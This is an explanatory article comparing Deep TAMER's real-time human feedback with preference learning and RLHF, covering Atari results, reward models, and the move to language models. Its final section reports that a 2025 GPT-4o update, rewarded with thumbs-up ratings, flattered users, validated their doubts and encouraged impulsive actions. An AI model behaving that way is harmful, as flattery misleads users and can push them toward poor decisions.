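Reinforcement learning agents now play Atari Bowling far better without human feedback than they did in 2017. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports a score of 260 for MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports the same score for Go-Explore, which stores promising situations, returns to them by restoring the simulator's saved state, and explores from there. It then trains an agent on the best sequences it has found. The previous best score under the same test conditions was 69.

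These agents needed enormous amounts of play. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, which it needed 78 billion frames to do. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) modified Agent57 to create MEME, which learns from much less data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, which learns partly from experience simulated by its own model of the game.

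| Agent | Frames of play | Bowling score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 1 billion | 34 | Kapturowski and colleagues |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 240 | Kapturowski and colleagues |
| Go-Explore | 10 billion | 260 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| MuZero | 200 million | 133 | *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* |
| Dreamer | 200 million | 250 | *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* |
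| MEME | 200 million | 262 | Kapturowski and colleagues |

Test conditions differ somewhat between these papers, but the best scores are close to the maximum of 270 and well above Deep TAMER's average of around 180. Deep reinforcement learning can therefore now master Bowling.

Deep TAMER's advantage in speed has held up better. At the usual four frames per decision, 200 million frames are 50 million decisions, about 2,800 times as many as in a 15-minute training session. Methods that learn from little data, such as SimPLe, are a closer comparison. SimPLe, an early method built for a limit of 100,000 decisions, scored 30 on Bowling, where random play scores 23. That limit is more than five times the number of decisions in a Deep TAMER session, not counting the encoder's training.

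## How does Deep TAMER differ from preference learning, and why did RLHF follow the other path?

In June 2017, three months before Deep TAMER, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a way to train a deep network on people's judgements of Atari play. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in which the agent did better, and the system learned a reward function from their choices. This approach, called preference learning, led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies later used to turn language models into chat assistants.

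### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained two networks. One was the agent's policy. The other was a reward model, which estimates how good each moment of play is. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible over time.
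2. The program takes pairs of clips from the agent's play, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says they can't tell, in which case the program discards the pair.
3. The reward model learns to predict the person's choices, and its new estimates become the agent's reward.

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

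P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards of the two clips, summed over each clip's steps. If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. This is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 0.71.

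Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. The person never has to decide what counts as a zero or a one. Deep TAMER instead trains its network to reproduce the trainer's numbers.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The agents trained on seven Atari games used 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results were mixed. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the score because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run.

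The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour.

### Who looks ahead?

| | Deep TAMER on Bowling | Preference learning on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Signals approval or disapproval while the agent plays | Compares two recorded clips |
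| What the network learns | How the trainer would rate an action | A reward that explains the person's choices |
| How the agent acts | Takes the action with the highest predicted rating | Maximises predicted reward over time |
| Human input | About 1,000 signals in 15 minutes | 5,500 comparisons in about 5 hours |
| Agent's experience | Thousands of steps | 50 million steps |
| Simulator needed during training | No | Yes |

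Most of these differences arise because Deep TAMER relies on the trainer to anticipate the consequences of the agent's actions, while preference learning leaves this to the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in it. In preference learning, people only indicate which events are good, and the algorithm has to learn how to bring them about. This takes far more experience, but the agent can also discover useful moves that no person would have known to praise.

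Someone comparing clips of Bowling would presumably prefer those in which pins fall. The algorithm would then have to connect the falling pins with a throw made a few seconds earlier. Bowling was not among the seven games, so how well the algorithm would have done is unknown. The two papers have no task in common, so their results cannot be compared directly.

Warnell and colleagues argued that their method had the advantages of needing no simulator while the person was teaching and of running on a consumer laptop. They estimated that preference learning needed around 10 million steps of experience, which they thought possible only on "extremely powerful hardware". The simulator argument is strong for robots, because 50 million steps at the Atari agents' rate of 15 decisions a second would take about 39 days of continuous play. The hardware argument is weaker, because Christiano and colleagues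 trained each Atari agent in about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, at a cost of about $25. Five hours of human labour cost more, about $36 at the US minimum wage.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that TAMER had been tried only in "much simpler settings", where an agent can learn a good policy quickly. They also thought that training on Atari games, which could take thousands of hours, was too long for a person to feasibly stay present throughout. That was a fair description of the evidence in June 2017. Deep TAMER then learned the Atari game Bowling from pixels with the trainer present throughout, so the objection does not hold for every Atari game. But Bowling is unusually easy for a person to teach, and Warnell and colleagues did not try any of the seven games on which preference learning had been tested.

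### Are comparisons better than scores?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. To see how this choice affected learning, they also trained a reward model on scores. They used each clip's true total reward as its score and trained the model to predict it, using a squared-error loss like Deep TAMER's.

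Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks. The researchers thought this was because the rewards in those tasks vary widely in size, which makes the exact numbers hard to predict. In the Atari games they had capped the rewards, so the model had to predict little more than whether a reward was positive or negative. Scores and comparisons gave clearly different results on individual Atari games, but neither was better overall.

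In this test a program supplied both the scores and the comparisons from the true reward, so it shows which kind of data a network learns from more easily. It leaves out human inconsistency, the main reason for using comparisons.

*Pref-GUIDE* provides evidence from real people, reusing the ratings of the 50 trainers in the GUIDE study. It used an image-recognition network to find stretches of play that looked alike, and found that a trainer often gave very different ratings to nearly identical scenes at different times. The paper attributes this to people rewarding exploration early in training but later expecting progress towards the goal. The pattern was less obvious in the modified Bowling, where the task is short and the scene hardly changes. The evidence consists of plots, and careless rating could produce a similar scatter, so it does not establish that trainers' standards rose.

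To reduce the problem, the researchers turned ten successive ratings, covering about 5 seconds, into 45 pairs. The stretch of play with the higher rating counted as preferred, unless the two ratings differed by less than 5% of the scale, in which case the pair counted as a tie. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to each trainer's pairs. After training with a person, as in GUIDE, the agents continued with the reward model in the trainer's place for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each of the two maze tasks. GUIDE did the same with a model that predicted the ratings themselves.

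| Reward model | 15 trainers with the best cognitive test scores | All 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer's ratings turned into comparisons | Beat GUIDE on all three tasks | Slightly worse than GUIDE on Find Treasure |
| Comparisons decided by a vote of all trainers' models | Best overall | Best overall |

In both maze tasks, the voting version even beat an agent trained with a reward designed by experts. Its lead over GUIDE comes partly from using the judgements of 50 people instead of one. In Bowling, however, a single model trained on everyone's pooled data did better than voting.

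Without the 5-second limit, the program compared ratings from any two points in the session, and performance fell even though it used the same people's ratings. This supports the idea that a rating is most meaningful when compared with others made at about the same time.

The same conversion might not help Deep TAMER much. Its trainers sent a signal about every 1.25 seconds, so 5 seconds would contain only about four signals. Each signal covers 3.8 seconds of play, so the program would often compare nearly identical sets of steps.

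### A parallel line of research

Deep TAMER appeared too late to have influenced Christiano and colleagues. They traced their approach to earlier preference research, especially two papers by Akrour and colleagues, who had people compare whole runs of an agent, and one by Wilson and colleagues, who used short segments. They cited TAMER as related work but described its algorithm as less similar to theirs. Arumugam and colleagues later called Christiano's method "TAMER-inspired", perhaps because it also learns a model of human judgement, but Christiano and colleagues' own account is better evidence of where their idea came from.

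Later writers have classified Deep TAMER differently. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined preferences with recordings of expert play and named Christiano and colleagues as their direct predecessor. They put Deep TAMER in a separate category, "policy feedback", because its feedback trains the policy directly rather than a reward function. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) instead presents the original TAMER as one of the first methods similar to modern RLHF, since it learns a reward model from human scores. He treats the 2017 preference paper as the primary reference for RLHF and Deep TAMER as a later extension of TAMER.

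Both classifications are reasonable. H-hat is a learned model of human judgement, like the reward model in RLHF, but it also determines the policy without further learning.

### From games to language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied preference learning to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. People read four continuations of a text and chose the best. After training on 5,000 of these choices to write in a requested style, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising took 60,000 choices and went less well. The models mostly copied whole sentences, possibly because some labellers looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy.

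*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used closer supervision of labellers and about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to instructions of all kinds. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. People preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

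Comparisons work better for text than for games. Two clips of a game usually begin in different situations, so one may look better only because the agent started in a better position. A language model can answer the same prompt several times, which makes the comparison fairer, and the person comparing the answers needs to read the prompt only once.

People also do not need to judge summaries in real time. A reader can finish a summary before judging it, and Stiennon and colleagues sent their labellers large batches of summaries to compare. The reward applied to the whole summary, which avoids Deep TAMER's problem of matching a late signal to the moment it refers to.

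Preference learning needs a large amount of experience, but this is also a smaller obstacle for language models, which can produce that experience by writing text, without a robot or a simulated physical world. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million text samples to train each policy, which would be impractical for a machine that has to act in the physical world. The main advantages that Warnell and colleagues claimed for Deep TAMER therefore matter much less for text.

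Standard RLHF for language models shares some of TAMER's short-sightedness. Lambert explains that it usually treats a whole response as a single action, with no later actions to plan for. Maximising the predicted reward then means seeking the best immediate judgement, as TAMER does. But Deep TAMER can rate all four actions in Bowling and take the best, whereas a language model has too many possible responses to rate them all, so reinforcement learning gradually makes the highly rated ones more likely.

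This research probably also built on comparisons partly because Paul Christiano was an author of the 2017 paper and of all three language-model papers. None of these papers tested Deep TAMER on text, but Ziegler and colleagues reported from early experiments that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores, and that in artificial tests comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

### The return of ratings

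Comparisons remain the usual choice for RLHF, according to Lambert, but ratings of single responses have returned in a simple form. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on labels that marked each response only as desirable or undesirable. Such labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, since a chat application can collect them with a thumbs-up button. On models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or exceeded direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

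In their main tests, Ethayarajh and colleagues made labels by splitting comparisons, marking the preferred response as desirable and the other as undesirable. They report that KTO's success did not depend on deriving the data from comparisons, and conclude that no single training objective is best in every setting.

Deep TAMER treats a label as a fixed score, whereas KTO assumes that people judge a response relative to what the model would typically produce, so its reference point moves as the model changes. COACH similarly assumes that people judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour.

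Ratings can also make a model's behaviour worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was excessively eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company thought they had probably made the problem worse, in combination with other changes.

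A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, which may be before they know whether the advice was any good. TAMER also depends on the trainer to foresee how an action will turn out. Switching to comparisons might not solve this, since a person may also prefer the more flattering of two answers, and Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases that preference data can pass on to a model.
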